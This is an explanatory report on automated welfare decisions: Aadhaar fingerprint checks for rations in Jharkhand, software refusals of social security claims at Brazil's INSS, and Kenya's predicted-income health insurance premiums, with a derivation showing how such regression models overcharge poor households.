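Drèze and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion, summed up as "pain without gain", from a smaller survey of 890 households in June 2017. In villages where the fingerprint readers needed an internet connection, customers averaged 1.5 trips a month, compared with 1.1 in the other villages. About 7 percent of households had no member with an Aadhaar number, and many of these were elderly couples or widows living alone. Customers received about 93 percent of their entitlement with or without online checks. Unlike the trial, the survey had no data on deliveries to the shops, so it could not measure leakage directly, and it excluded shops with more than 250 cards or with customers from several villages.

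Drèze and colleagues raise a technical doubt about the trial because it did not report leakage in the two groups before the checks began. If the early group had started with more leakage, a real improvement could have looked like no change. Random assignment of 132 sub-districts makes a large initial difference unlikely, but the starting figures would have shown whether there was one.

### Cancelled cards

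In March 2017, Jharkhand's most senior civil servant announced that ration cards without an Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April, and that the state had already declared nearly 300,000 cards invalid. The government later gave totals as high as 1.16 million. In September 2017, it listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements.

According to The Wire, an Indian news site, the researchers sampled 3,901 ration cards and found that the state had cancelled 213 of them. Of these, 26 were fake and the rest, about 88 percent, belonged to real households. Families whose cards had no Aadhaar link tended to be poorer, less educated and from lower castes. Drèze and colleagues add that nobody told the owners their cards had been cancelled, and that the state had still not published a list by 2020.

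The lack of random assignment doesn't weaken this finding, because the question was whether a household existed, not what would have happened without the policy. The evidence is better than Telangana's re-check, which covered only families who applied for one. If the same share of the first 300,000 cancelled cards belonged to real households, about 260,000 families lost a card.

The Wire reports that all the real households also qualified for rations, which goes slightly too far because a real household can be too rich to qualify. Drèze and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such households to be a small minority, because most households in rural Jharkhand are eligible. In any case, the state cancelled the cards for lacking a number, without checking what the owners earned.

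One of the cancelled cards belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died on 28 September 2017. Neighbours and activists said she had been asking for rice, which her family did not have. The government attributed her death to malaria, but the state's food minister confirmed that it had cancelled the card because the family had not linked it to Aadhaar.

### Cutting supplies to match the records

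The fingerprint readers gave the state a digital record of what each shop had distributed. From July 2017, the state reduced each dealer's next delivery by the amount of grain the dealer should still have had, a procedure called reconciliation. If a family of four did not collect its 20 kilograms in June, the dealer would get 20 kilograms less in July and so would gain nothing by keeping the June ration.

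Jharkhand applied the rule to everything the readers had recorded since installation. By the end of June, the average dealer in the early group supposedly had more than 7,700 kilograms in stock, about as much as a shop with 300 cards distributes in a month. Many dealers had already sold some or all of it. The state still told dealers to serve customers from these stocks, and some customers found their shop had no grain.

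The records also allow a rough estimate of how much theft the supply cuts could prevent. A surplus of 7,700 kilograms over 11 months is 700 kilograms a month, or roughly a tenth of each delivery. Total leakage was about a fifth, so perhaps half of it never appeared in the records, because dealers gave customers less grain than they recorded or recorded false sales. Some dealers may have had the surplus in store, but the estimate implies that even perfect enforcement would have missed much of the theft.

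In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people received no rations in the areas that had adopted fingerprint checks early. Deliveries there fell by about 38 percent on average. Over the four months, 49 percent of the reduction, by value, came out of families' rations, and the other 51 percent came from lower leakage. In the areas that adopted the checks late, where the readers had been recording for only two months, the surpluses were smaller and both deliveries and rations fell by less.

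After dealers and customers complained, the state suspended the supply cuts within four months. It brought them back in August 2018. Muralidharan and colleagues later lowered their estimate of how many legitimate beneficiaries lost rations at some point, from more than two million to between 1.5 and 2 million.

The state imposed the supply cuts everywhere at once, leaving no untouched group for comparison, so the researchers looked for a sudden break in July 2017. Deliveries and leakage had been steady for months, then fell sharply. Sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, showed no similar fall. This is good evidence that the supply cuts caused the change. The same method supports the finding of harm to customers, which Drèze and colleagues accept, and it would be inconsistent to trust the method for one result but not the other.

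### Whether theft really fell

Drèze and colleagues argue that the fall in measured leakage was mostly a one-time recovery of grain that dealers had kept earlier. For example, a dealer might receive 7,500 kilograms in June, hand out 6,500 and store 1,000. If the state sends only 6,500 kilograms in July, the dealer can use the stored grain to hand out 7,500. Leakage, measured as deliveries minus rations received, would be 1,000 kilograms in June and minus 1,000 in July, even though nobody stole anything. Part of the fall may represent prevented theft, because a dealer who had planned to sell the stored grain would have lost money, but the state could recover each dealer's old stock only once.

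The effect also faded quickly. The researchers' estimates imply that by the fourth month leakage was above its earlier trend, while customers were still getting less than before. Drèze told The Wire that calling this a victory over corruption was like shooting out a car's tyres and taking credit for the lighter traffic.

In their reply, Muralidharan and colleagues put more weight on July, when the state followed its own rules most closely. Lower leakage accounted for 66 percent of that month's reduction in deliveries, and customers bore the other 34 percent. Later the state granted so many exemptions that official records showed many dealers with less than zero grain in stock. July is a better guide to how strict enforcement first affects dealers. But the exemptions were also part of the policy's result, so the later months better show what happens when a government has to keep enforcing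 an unpopular rule.

The reply also cites evidence from the randomised part of the study. Dealers often pay bribes to get a licence, and the researchers asked them how large they expected future bribes to be. Before the supply cuts, dealers in the late group expected about 81,200 rupees, and dealers in the early group expected 58,400 rupees less. This suggests that dealers with fingerprint readers thought a licence would soon bring in much less stolen grain. They may also have disliked the machines and the arguments with customers, which would make a licence less attractive even if theft continued. The answers measure only what dealers expected, and the supply cuts then lasted only four months.

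Some dealers got around the records by taking a customer's fingerprint and giving no grain, or by telling a customer that a successful scan had failed. The trial's data suggest that shops recorded some sales to people who had received nothing. A dealer could also take a bigger cut from everyone's ration to make up for a smaller delivery.

Part of the public argument was about how Muralidharan and colleagues had described their results. A tweet announcing the study credited the Aadhaar requirement with a "considerable reduction in leakage", next to an image of a title page describing the evidence as experimental. The randomised experiment had found no such reduction. The researchers replied that they had not meant to mislead and were equally confident in their experimental and non-experimental evidence, but they agreed that they should have distinguished between the two.

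### Whether a better transition would have prevented the harm

Muralidharan and colleagues blame most of the harm on the decision to hold dealers responsible for up to 11 months of old grain. They estimate that if every shop had started with a recorded stock of zero, leakage would still have fallen significantly, though by less, and customers would not have suffered significant losses on average.

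The researchers reached this estimate by comparing the two groups. Random assignment had given the early group much larger recorded surpluses, so they could measure how the size of a surplus affected customers and project the result to a surplus of zero. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose customers lost 30 rupees' worth of food a month where shops started with 7,000 kilograms on record, and 10 rupees where they started with 2,000. A straight line through those two points gives a loss of 2 rupees a month with no recorded surplus.

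Drèze and colleagues call this "very speculative" and doubt that random assignment can isolate the effect of the surpluses. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that the lottery determined which shops had larger surpluses, and that nobody has suggested another way it could have affected the results. Customers lost more in the areas with larger surpluses, and random assignment makes it likely that the retrospective rule caused some of the harm, so their reply is convincing on this point.

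The projection to zero also assumes that losses keep shrinking in a straight line below the smallest surpluses, which the data cannot confirm because no shop in the study began without a surplus. The early group had also used the readers for nine months longer. If its dealers had learned to falsify records in that time, they might have responded differently to the supply cuts for reasons unrelated to their stocks. The researchers' plan for analysing the supply cuts also dates from April 2018, after they had finished collecting data. This matters more for the projection, which depends on the model, than for the abrupt fall in July, which is easy to see without a complicated model.

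Even after a fresh start, dealers would still have some reason to turn customers away. Drèze and colleagues give the example of a widow whose rough fingerprints never scan. Before the supply cuts, a dealer could give her rice without losing anything, because the state replaced it the next month. Under reconciliation, the dealer loses any grain given out that the fingerprint reader does not record. She might go hungry even if customers did well on average, so the rule would need a manual override that also credited the dealer for serving her.

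The two teams also explain the contrast with Andhra Pradesh differently. Drèze and colleagues think smartcards would be simpler and more reliable than online checks. Muralidharan and colleagues found that the checks did no more harm in areas with poor connections, or where shops had to work online, and they blame the state's focus on saving money instead. Their explanation is plausible, but the two states' priorities were not randomly assigned, and their programs also differed in other ways. Andhra Pradesh paid cash through newly hired local women, while Jharkhand distributed food through established dealers who already profited from theft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of each government's priorities.

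Supply cuts resumed in August 2018, after the study had ended. Evidence of their consequences could have settled much of the argument, but both teams wrote in 2020 that the consequences were unknown.

### Ration checks in the rest of India

Jharkhand's four months of supply cuts were unusually harmful. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that fingerprint checks normally exclude a much smaller share of people. In a large 2019 survey that Muralidharan and colleagues review, 1.5 percent of ration users reported losing rations because of problems with Aadhaar and 3.2 percent for other reasons, though a family can face both kinds of problem.

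Failed scans are much more common than lost rations. In a 2018 survey of 633 households in Rajasthan, less than a quarter of beneficiaries passed the check on the first attempt, but about 96 percent passed within four. Policy Circle's *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* puts the national failure rate at only 6.5 percent, or 20.3 million of 312 million biometric attempts a month. Those attempts include banking and other services, which may partly explain the lower rate. The article treats the failures as more than 20 million affected people, but one person can fail several times before succeeding.

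People who have linked a card to Aadhaar can still fail the fingerprint check later because their bodies change. The Wire's *Digital Exclusion Poor Elderly Face the Brunt of Aadhaar Based Authentication Errors* describes Sukra Oram, an 82-year-old who had enrolled but could no longer pass the check after her hands changed with age. She died without recovering her benefits.

India has since extended identity checks to the whole ration system. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication of 800M ration beneficiaries underway* reported in July 2025 that the government was re-verifying all 800 million beneficiaries. Migrant workers could complete the check at a nearby ration shop without travelling home.

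## Automatic benefit decisions in Brazil

India's ration shops use software to check people's identity, and Brazil's social security institute, INSS, also uses it to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit. Auditors there have checked refusals by both software and officials, so Brazil offers some of the best evidence on which makes fewer mistakes.

*Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) reports that INSS pays about 37 million people and receives more than 700,000 new claims a month. INSS had 19,510 staff in 2023, when a union thought it needed at least 30,000 to clear its backlog. By September 2025 it had 18,785 (Imenes, 2025). INSS is supposed to answer claims within 45 days, but 1.88 million people had been waiting longer than that in January 2026 (O Popular, 2026).

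### From online form to decision

INSS began automating decisions in September 2017, starting with old-age pensions for urban workers. CGU's *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by the federal Comptroller General, found that the institute had neither planned the change nor assessed its risks. Once INSS had moved claims online and begun to accept records in its own database in place of paper proof, software could handle some claims from start to finish.

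A claim now goes through these steps:

1. The applicant fills in a form, usually in an app called Meu INSS, and can attach documents.
2. The software looks up the applicant in government databases, mainly CNIS, the national register of jobs and social security contributions.
3. It adds codes to the claim for features that matter, such as too few years of contributions.
4. The codes, the applicant's answers and the types of document attached make up a "scenario". INSS has programmed an action for each scenario, which may be to send the claim to the system that grants benefits, ask for more documents or refuse the claim immediately.
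5. Officials decide the claims that the software cannot settle, including many of those for which it has requested documents.

Most of this automation is rule-based, although INSS also uses machine learning to group pending claims and find new ones to automate. Few people inside the institute can say exactly what the rules are. In October 2025, its own auditors found 536 active scenarios for six types of benefit but no document describing what each one contained, according to INSS's *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026).

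The software registers whether an applicant has attached a particular type of document, but it does not read the document. But when Dataprev, the state company that built the system, unveiled it in 2019 under the name Isaac, it said the program could extract text from scanned papers. The name later disappeared from official documents. Nicolás and Sampaio asked INSS how the system made decisions, and it refused to tell them, citing security.

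The decisions therefore depend heavily on CNIS, which has serious gaps. In 2021 the federal audit court, TCU, found incomplete, invalid or inconsistent information in 24.3 million individual entries.

### The growth of automatic refusals

Software made 17 percent of the decisions at INSS, Brazil's social security institute, in 2022 and 36 percent in 2023. The institute set a target of 55 percent for the end of 2025, counting refusals as well as grants.

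| Period | Automatic grants | Automatic refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 285,989 | 204,275 | 42% |
| 2022 | 455,829 | 869,558 | 66% |
| January to June 2025, six benefit types | 263,188 | 280,231 | 52% |

The last row covers fewer benefits than the others, so the lower share does not establish that the software became more likely to grant a claim. The change between 2021 and 2022 is much clearer, with automatic refusals more than quadrupling while automatic grants rose by 59 percent. In 2022 software made only 9 percent of all grants but, by Nicolás and Sampaio's figures, about 30 percent of all refusals.

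Refusals are easier to automate than approvals because software can refuse a pension when a single condition fails, but can grant one only when the records satisfy every condition. Many of these refusals were surely correct, since a 50-year-old can apply for an old-age pension from a phone and the software can rightly reject the application within minutes.

Other refusals came from a badly worded question. The form for maternity pay asked women whether they had stopped working from the birth. Some apparently thought this meant giving up work for good, answered no, and were refused automatically, whereas an official could have asked what they meant. INSS refused 7,064 urban maternity claims on this ground in 2021 and 60,379 in 2022, when software made 51,883 of the refusals.

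### Refusals that depended on the form

The institute's auditors examined 261 automatic refusals of pensions, maternity pay, and benefits for the families of dead or imprisoned workers from the first half of 2025. In 110 of them, or 42 percent, the refusal depended on answers that conflicted with the applicant's documents or the government's records.

In one case, a legal representative applied for a survivor's pension for an 11-year-old whose parent had died. The form asked for "your" relationship to the dead person and whether "you" had a disability. The representative answered as an adult child with no disability, and the software refused the pension. The auditors concluded that such claims would get a proper review only if applicants gave false answers. Another form recorded a one-year-old as legally independent of their parents.

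Other applicants answered that they had no documents to prove they had lived with a partner, then attached some. The software relied on the answer and ignored the attachments. Some applicants for survivors' pensions then received letters saying that their documents did not prove the relationship, although neither the software nor an official had read the documents.

The 110 cases are not all wrongful refusals. With clearer answers, the software might have granted a claim, asked for documents or passed it to an official, who might still have refused it. Two women in the sample were refused maternity pay because of the question about stopping work, which CGU had criticised in 2023. Both were in fact on leave. One applied again and an official granted the benefit. The other was not insured at the time of the birth, so the refusal was correct even though the software's reason for it was wrong.

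The 42 percent figure is also approximate. The auditors attribute 46 refusals of survivors' pensions to inconsistent answers but report finding such answers in only 37 of those claims. They also sampled similar numbers of cases from most types of benefit, apparently regardless of how common each type was, so applying the percentage to all 280,231 refusals would give an unreliable total.

Some errors were unrelated to the applicants' answers. When databases cannot confirm that someone did farm work in certain years, the institute's rules require an official to examine the evidence. The auditors list nine rural claims that the software refused without this step. Two of the applicants would have had enough years for a pension if they had proved the missing ones. The software also made mistakes in applicants' favour, for example by accepting an entry in the fishing register as proof of farm work.

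The worst form was for a pension for children with disabilities caused by the Zika virus. It included the question "Optou pelo B60?" ("Did you opt for B60?") without explaining that B60 was the institute's code for the pension they were applying for. In 24 of 36 sampled refusals, the applicant had answered no. The software refused 541 of the 563 claims it decided in the first half of 2025, and the sampled files contained no reason for refusal.

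### Software compared with officials

TCU compared officials' refusals from 2023 with automatic refusals from January to May 2024. Anota Manaus reports that 13.2 percent of the officials' refusals were wrong, compared with 10.94 percent of the software's. The software appears to have done slightly better than the officials it was replacing.

Both figures are shares of refusals, not of eligible people, so they do not directly measure exclusion error. Imenes adds them together and concludes that 24.14 percent of refusals were wrong, but the rate for all refusals has to lie somewhere between the two. A rough conversion to exclusion error is possible. If TCU's rate also applied to the first half of 2025, about 30,700 of the 280,231 automatic refusals were wrong. If every automatic grant was right, then:

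exclusion error = 30,700 ÷ (30,700 + 263,200) ≈ 10.4%

The same calculation for 2022 gives about 17 percent, because the software refused nearly twice as many claims as it granted. An agency can therefore exclude more eligible people even if its refusals stay just as accurate.

The comparison between software and officials is weaker than it looks, mainly because INSS leaves complicated claims to officials. Suppose officials are wrong in 5 percent of their refusals of simple claims and 15 percent of their refusals of complicated ones, and that complicated claims make up four fifths of their refusals. Their overall error rate would be 13 percent. Software that handled only simple claims and was wrong in 11 percent of its refusals would look better, although its error rate on simple claims would be more than twice that of officials.

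TCU also found that another 28.64 percent of the automatic refusals had inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong decision. If only 8 percent of these doubtful refusals were wrong, the software's rate of wrong refusals would equal the officials' 13.2 percent. If all of them were wrong, the software's rate would be almost 40 percent. Officials' refusals may have included doubtful cases too, so these figures do not prove that the software was worse.

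The gap could also be due to chance. Neither Anota Manaus nor Imenes gives the sample sizes, and TCU would have needed about 1,600 refusals of each kind to clearly distinguish a difference of 2.3 percentage points from chance. The periods also differ, and the audit left out disability benefits and welfare payments to poor elderly and disabled people. We can fairly conclude that both officials and software wrongly refused many people, but not that software was more accurate. A better test would have officials decide a random sample of the claims that software had decided, without telling them the results.

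INSS replies that about 92 percent of its decisions are correct, citing its quality programme, Supertec, which left the outcome unchanged in 91.8 percent of nearly 30,000 cases. This does not necessarily contradict TCU, since Supertec appears to cover grants as well as refusals. But Imenes reports that Supertec supervisors wrongly confirmed or rejected a decision in 7.5 percent of the cases that auditors sampled. Among officials who completed a claim in 2021, 57 percent had none of their work reviewed.

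### Bonuses for speed

The officials in this comparison were also under pressure to decide quickly. INSS measures their productivity mainly by how many claims they complete, and those who meet their targets can earn more. Aroldo Cedraz, the TCU minister in charge of the audit, warned that this could lead officials to refuse claims because refusing seems faster. Officials get no extra points for the additional work of explaining a refusal properly.

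For example, an official might need 20 minutes to refuse an incomplete claim but an hour to request the missing papers and read them. If each counts as one completed claim, refusing earns three times as many points per hour. A conscientious official can still ask for the papers, but will have to make up the time elsewhere.

Officials told TCU that management valued their productivity far more than the quality of their analysis. In its survey, 73 percent said their workload made it harder to keep up with changes in the law, and 40 percent said they usually worked beyond normal hours to meet their targets. Some asked colleagues for help in a WhatsApp group because it was quicker than waiting for official technical advice.

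INSS (2026) told the news organisation Agência Pública that about 40 percent of the institute's staff work entirely from home, with targets 30 percent higher than those for office work. INSS says it has found no harm from remote work and that the higher targets ensure efficiency. But output can rise because people waste less time or because they take less care, and no one can tell which from a count of completed claims.

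Automation makes these targets harder to meet. Software decides the easy claims, so the claims left for officials are more complicated on average, and officials have too little time for each one if the targets stay the same. TCU told INSS to adjust the targets to reflect this. Some of the mistakes behind the officials' 13.2 percent may therefore be an indirect result of automation, since officials with more time might have made fewer.

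The institute has also assigned few people to look after the software. CGU found that only 12 employees worked directly or indirectly on automated decisions, and that one person was assessing the 348 problems and suggestions colleagues had submitted by the end of 2022.

### What happened after a refusal

TCU traced what later happened to refused applicants. Anota Manaus reports that 27 percent got their benefit after a review, 13 percent through the courts and 37 percent only after making a new claim. These are more likely to be shares of the wrongly refused claims, although the article describes them as shares of the refused claims in the sample. They add up to 77 percent, which would be hard to reconcile with an error rate of 11 to 13 percent if they covered all refusals. If they cover only the wrongful ones, nearly a quarter of the people INSS had wrongly refused had apparently still not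 received the benefit.

The institute's auditors separately followed 261 applicants who had been refused automatically. Of these, 78 made another claim, and 24 of those made two or more. Fifteen eventually got the benefit, all through decisions made by officials. This suggests that human review can correct the software's mistakes, but only for people who claim again.

In 2022 applicants formally appealed only 6.8 percent of refusals. The figures imply that they appealed about 5.8 percent of automatic refusals and 7.2 percent of those made by officials. The lower rate could mean that the software's refusals were more often correct. It could also mean that people did not understand them well enough to object, since 241 of the 261 files auditors examined lacked some of the required records. Filing a new claim may also seem easier than appealing.

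Going to court can take years. Imenes describes a woman who first applied for a rural pension in 1985. INSS refused, and she applied again in 2020. A court recognised her right to it in March 2025, when she was 101. Her first refusal came decades before INSS had automated anything, so returning decisions to officials would not by itself make mistakes easy to correct.

### The shorter queue in 2026

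The queue reached 3.13 million claims in February 2026, then fell to 1.55 million in July. O Popular describes this as a push to clear the backlog before that year's elections. The number of people waiting more than 45 days fell by 80 percent between January and July, to 374,000. Máximo reports that by late August the average decision took 35 days.

Refusals also rose. Jornal de Brasília's *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026) reports a 66.5 percent increase, apparently compared with 2021. Grants rose even faster, so the increase in refusals doesn't by itself show that INSS shortened the queue by turning more people away.

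| Monthly average | 2021 | January to May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 396,300 | 683,800 | +72.5% |
| Refusals | 401,500 | 668,600 | +66.5% |
| Share refused | 50% | 49% | −1 point |

INSS was deciding many more claims and refusing about the same share of them. The totals do not show whether those refusals were correct. *Fila do INSS cai no Rio de Janeiro* (Scofield, 2026) reports that waiting times in the state of Rio de Janeiro halved while refusals rose by 74 percent, but refusals can be expected to rise when an office works through a backlog.

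Refusals also shorten the queue by less than the totals suggest, because applicants can make a new claim after 30 days. If they did so at the rate found in the auditors' sample, about 30 percent, each month's 668,600 refusals would eventually add about 200,000 claims to the queue.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from software. Bahia Notícias' *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (2026) reports that the ministry said staff numbers were low at the time. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that the institute had made no significant progress towards its goal of granting 50 percent of benefits automatically. Officials may have been deciding claims faster, or software may have been refusing more of them. In either case, it would be important to repeat the 2023 and 2024 checks on refusals.

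### The June 2026 order

On 10 June 2026 TCU ruled on a new audit of the automatic system. It found that automation had only partly achieved its aims of shortening the queue and speeding up decisions. INSS had relied on software from the 1990s. It finished moving to newer systems in 2026, but there was not yet enough evidence that they worked better.

The audit also found that people could lose money even when the software approved their claim. If a worker has 30 years of contributions on file but five have a missing date or some other problem, the software can calculate the pension from the other 25. The worker may never learn that correcting the record would have increased the payment. The institute's auditors had also found that in 50 of 60 automatic grants, the monthly amount differed from the one the applicant had seen when applying.

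TCU gave INSS up to 180 days to start paying the undisputed amount and formally telling applicants about any problems in their records that, if fixed, could raise it. This lets people collect a pension while they look for old payslips, but it does not help those whose claims the software rejected outright.

The deadline is 7 December 2026 if counted from the day of the ruling. As of 5 December, INSS still had time to comply, and it was unclear whether it had made the changes.

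## Income prediction for health insurance in Kenya

Brazil's software can look up a worker's jobs and contributions in a national register, but Kenya has no comparable record for most of its people. About 83 percent of its workers are informal, including market traders, small farmers and day labourers without payslips. The Social Health Authority (SHA), which took over public health insurance in October 2024, charges informal workers' households a share of their income. It doesn't know what they earn, so it predicts their income with a proxy means test, the method the Philippines used to choose welfare recipients.

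Setting premiums from predicted income requires a more accurate model than choosing who receives grants. To hand out grants, a ministry only needs to know which households fall below a cut-off, so a mistake about a family far from the cut-off does no harm. A premium depends on the predicted amount itself, so almost any mistake changes a household's bill. According to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), Kenya already used such systems for student loans and food subsidies, but the health insurance system is the first meant to assess nearly every household in the country.

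### From household traits to a premium

Employers deduct 2.75 percent of a salaried worker's gross pay. Other households owe 2.75 percent of their income "as determined by the means testing instrument", according to the regulations quoted in Nation's *Kenyan households to pay 2.75pc to new Social Health Insurance Fund*. Both groups pay at least 300 shillings a month, or about $2.30.

People answer the questions on a phone, often with help from a volunteer health worker. They report what their roof is made of, what kind of toilet they use and whether they own a radio, and the system gives them their household's annual premium.

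After Kenya's ombudsman ordered SHA to answer a request for information, it disclosed the form of the model to journalists. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, explains that it is a linear regression on 43 household traits, which SHA fitted to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households:

log of consumption per person = constant + (weight 1 × trait 1) + … + (weight 43 × trait 43) + error

The model predicts consumption because people tend to report their spending more accurately than their earnings. Taking the logarithm of consumption keeps a few very rich households from dominating the result and makes each trait change the prediction by a percentage. For example, a weight of 0.10 raises predicted consumption by about 10.5 percent. Urban and rural households have separate weights.

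Africa Uncensored illustrates the effect with an invented farming couple, Kamau and Wanjiku, who have two children and have just had a bad harvest. After conversion to shillings, their phone adds 2,970 to their predicted monthly income, owning their home adds 3,287 and electricity adds 2,139, while their iron roof subtracts 1,710. None of the questions could reveal the bad harvest, and the model predicts a monthly income of 18,500 shillings. The couple earn 11,000, so their premium is 509 shillings a month instead of 303.

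Some of the weights seem to have the wrong sign. The couple's concrete floor lowers the prediction by 2,338 shillings, and their mud walls raise it by 126. A regression estimates what each trait adds after accounting for all the others, so a weight can have an unexpected sign and still improve the predictions. But it would be hard to explain to a family why having mud walls raised its bill.

### Why the model overcharges the poor

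This kind of model overestimates the consumption of the poorest households on average, even if the survey is perfect and everyone answers honestly. The size of the overestimate depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the model explains.

Let y be a household's true log consumption, μ the average of y over all households, ŷ the prediction and e the error, so that y = ŷ + e. Regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors, which leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions. (If they were correlated, a change in the weights could make the errors smaller.) The rest follows in four steps:

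1. Because e is uncorrelated with ŷ, the covariance of ŷ and y equals the variance of ŷ.
2. By definition, R² = variance of ŷ ÷ variance of y.
3. The slope of the line relating predictions to true values is the covariance of ŷ and y ÷ the variance of y, which therefore equals R².
4. So the average prediction for households with true value y is μ + R² × (y − μ).

On average, predictions are therefore R² times as far from the mean as actual log consumption is, and they overestimate log consumption by (1 − R²) × (μ − y). The fourth step is exact if log consumption and the predictions jointly follow a bell curve. Otherwise, it is the best straight-line approximation.

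Suppose that log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.6 and that R² is 0.46. A household two standard deviations below the mean has log consumption 1.2 below the mean, so the average overestimate is (1 − 0.46) × 1.2 = 0.648 in logs. This is a factor of e^0.648, or about 1.9, as a geometric mean. The table repeats the calculation for other households and for a better model.

| Household's true log consumption | Predicted ÷ true consumption, R² = 0.46 | Predicted ÷ true consumption, R² = 0.66 |
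|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 1.91 | 1.50 |
| 1 below | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| At the mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 above | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 2 above | 0.52 | 0.66 |

An agency could easily overlook this problem. Households with the same predicted log consumption have a true average close to the prediction, so the model looks accurate to anyone who sorts households by predicted income. Seeing the bias requires sorting them by true income, which the agency doesn't know.

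SHA could remove the average bias by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by the model's R² of 0.46. But this would also increase the typical error from a factor of about 1.6 to about 1.9, and the model would still overcharge roughly half of the poorest households. Only better information about each household can reduce both the bias and the error.

### The 2026 reconstruction

SHA did not release its weights, so Lighthouse Reports and Africa Uncensored, working with The Guardian, estimated their own. They obtained the 2021 survey, fitted the disclosed formula to 80 percent of the households and tested it on the other 20 percent. The model explained 66 percent of the variation in log consumption in urban areas and 46 percent in rural ones.

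The model overpredicted the consumption of 80 percent of the poorest households and predicted 16 percent correctly. It underpredicted that of more than 60 percent of the wealthiest. The exclusion error for the poorest 40 percent of households, meaning the share of them that the model placed above that group, was 39 percent. Among the poorest quarter, it misplaced more than half.

These results are close to what the mathematics predicts. If log consumption and the predictions follow a bell curve, a model with an R² of 0.46 would miss about 37 percent of the poorest 40 percent of households when the cut-off is set at the true consumption level that separates them from the rest. Selecting the 40 percent of households with the lowest predictions would reduce that to about 32 percent, because ranking offsets some of the predictions' shrinkage toward the average. A grant programme can select households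 by rank, but a scheme that charges premiums based on income has to estimate an amount for each household.

The model misclassified poor households more often if they had something that usually goes with higher income, such as electricity, a secondary education or a home in a richer county. It also did so more often if most of their members were women. One young woman in the survey worked as a farmhand in Meru County, usually walked four kilometres to work and ate less than she wanted to. The model put her income at nearly twice its true level, partly because she had finished high school and had electricity.

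Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The reconstruction cannot establish exactly what SHA charges, because the authority may clean the data or adjust the predictions in ways it did not disclose. The test also used answers collected by trained interviewers, whereas applicants fill in SHA's form themselves and may understate what they own. SHA says it takes some of the answers from government databases to prevent this.

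The survey's errors probably make the model look somewhat worse than it is. Some families seem very poor because they forgot to mention purchases or had an unusually bad month, and a prediction closer to the average may describe their normal circumstances better. But a family having a bad month may still be unable to pay its premium.

*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025), a paper by two Kenyan researchers, gave a more favourable estimate. It used lasso, a form of regression that drops the less useful traits, and reported an exclusion error of 25.9 percent for the poorest 40 percent. Its other headline result, an exclusion error of only 2.7 percent for the poorest quarter, is hard to believe because a smaller group of very poor households is normally harder to identify. The paper was withdrawn in May 2026 at the researchers' request, according to its catalogue entry, which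 gives no reason.

### Warnings before the launch

The government knew about the problem before it started charging people. SHA had hired IDinsight, an international consultancy, to evaluate the model. IDinsight delivered its report in late September 2024, days before the launch, and Africa Uncensored obtained a copy. The report called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It found that the survey predated several economic shocks and included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas. The consultants wrote that, without new data, the model was "highly likely to miscalculate" what people should pay.

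Old data could make the charges too low as well as too high. Prices have risen since 2021, so a formula that was still accurate in 2021 shillings would underestimate incomes in today's money. It would also give wrong incomes for families whose circumstances had changed, and it might overestimate the incomes of families who own things that have since become common among the poor.

No newer national survey was available, so IDinsight proposed changes to the model. The revised model would first sort households into low, middle and high income, then place each one in a narrower band. Fixed rules would then override some results, for example by moving every household whose head was retired or out of work to the band for incomes of 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight also recommended a way for people to contest their premiums. It estimated that predictions for low-income households would improve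 by 7 percent, but did not guarantee that the model would be better overall.

These changes made the results worse when the journalists tested them on the 2021 survey. The share of low-income households placed in the right band fell from 54 percent with the original regression to 47 percent with the revised version. IDinsight had collected some newer data, so its changes might have worked better on the population of 2024. It is unclear whether SHA ever used the changes. In November 2025 SHA told the journalists that it was still using the original regression, but in May 2026 it said it had incorporated advice from outside experts.

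David Khaoya, who co-wrote the withdrawn paper, had worked on the early design as a consultant to the health ministry. He told Africa Uncensored that the designers had to choose whether to prioritize classifying the poor or the rich correctly, and that the government chose the rich. He said a rich person whose bill is too low "will never own up", whereas a poor person whose bill is too high can appeal.

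The Philippine government had made the opposite choice for its welfare list, because it doubted that poor families could contest a mistake. Khaoya's argument depends on poor people being able to appeal and win. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi, appealed against her premium while pregnant, and SHA refused without giving a reason. One case is weak evidence of how appeals usually go, but SHA's published defence of the model included no figures for how many people had appealed or succeeded.

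An ordinary regression penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, so the disclosed formula does not itself favour identifying rich households. If SHA raised the predictions afterwards to identify more of them, the real system would be harsher on the poor than the reconstruction. As an extreme example, suppose SHA raised every rural prediction by the same proportion until predictions for households two standard deviations above the mean were correct on average. This would require multiplying every rural prediction by 1.9, and households two standard deviations below the mean would then appear to consume 3.7 times what they really did. One engineer recalled that the government had asked whether the model could have "a higher yield", but Africa Uncensored does not report whether anyone changed the model in response.

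### The authority's defence and the old flat fee

SHA replied to the investigation in May 2026, arguing in a statement quoted by Nairobi Leo that the old system had treated the poor much worse. Under the previous insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund (NHIF), informal workers paid a flat 500 shillings a month. That was 5 percent of a monthly income of 10,000 shillings, while someone earning a million shillings a month paid 1,700, or 0.17 percent.

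It is fair to compare the two systems, and the new one looks better in that comparison than in an audit against perfect predictions. The next table shows what three poor households would pay under each system, including when the model overestimates their income by a factor of 1.9.

| True monthly income | Old flat fee | New premium, correct prediction | New premium, income overestimated 1.9 times |
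|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 shillings | 500 (8.3%) | 300 (5.0%) | 314 (5.2%) |
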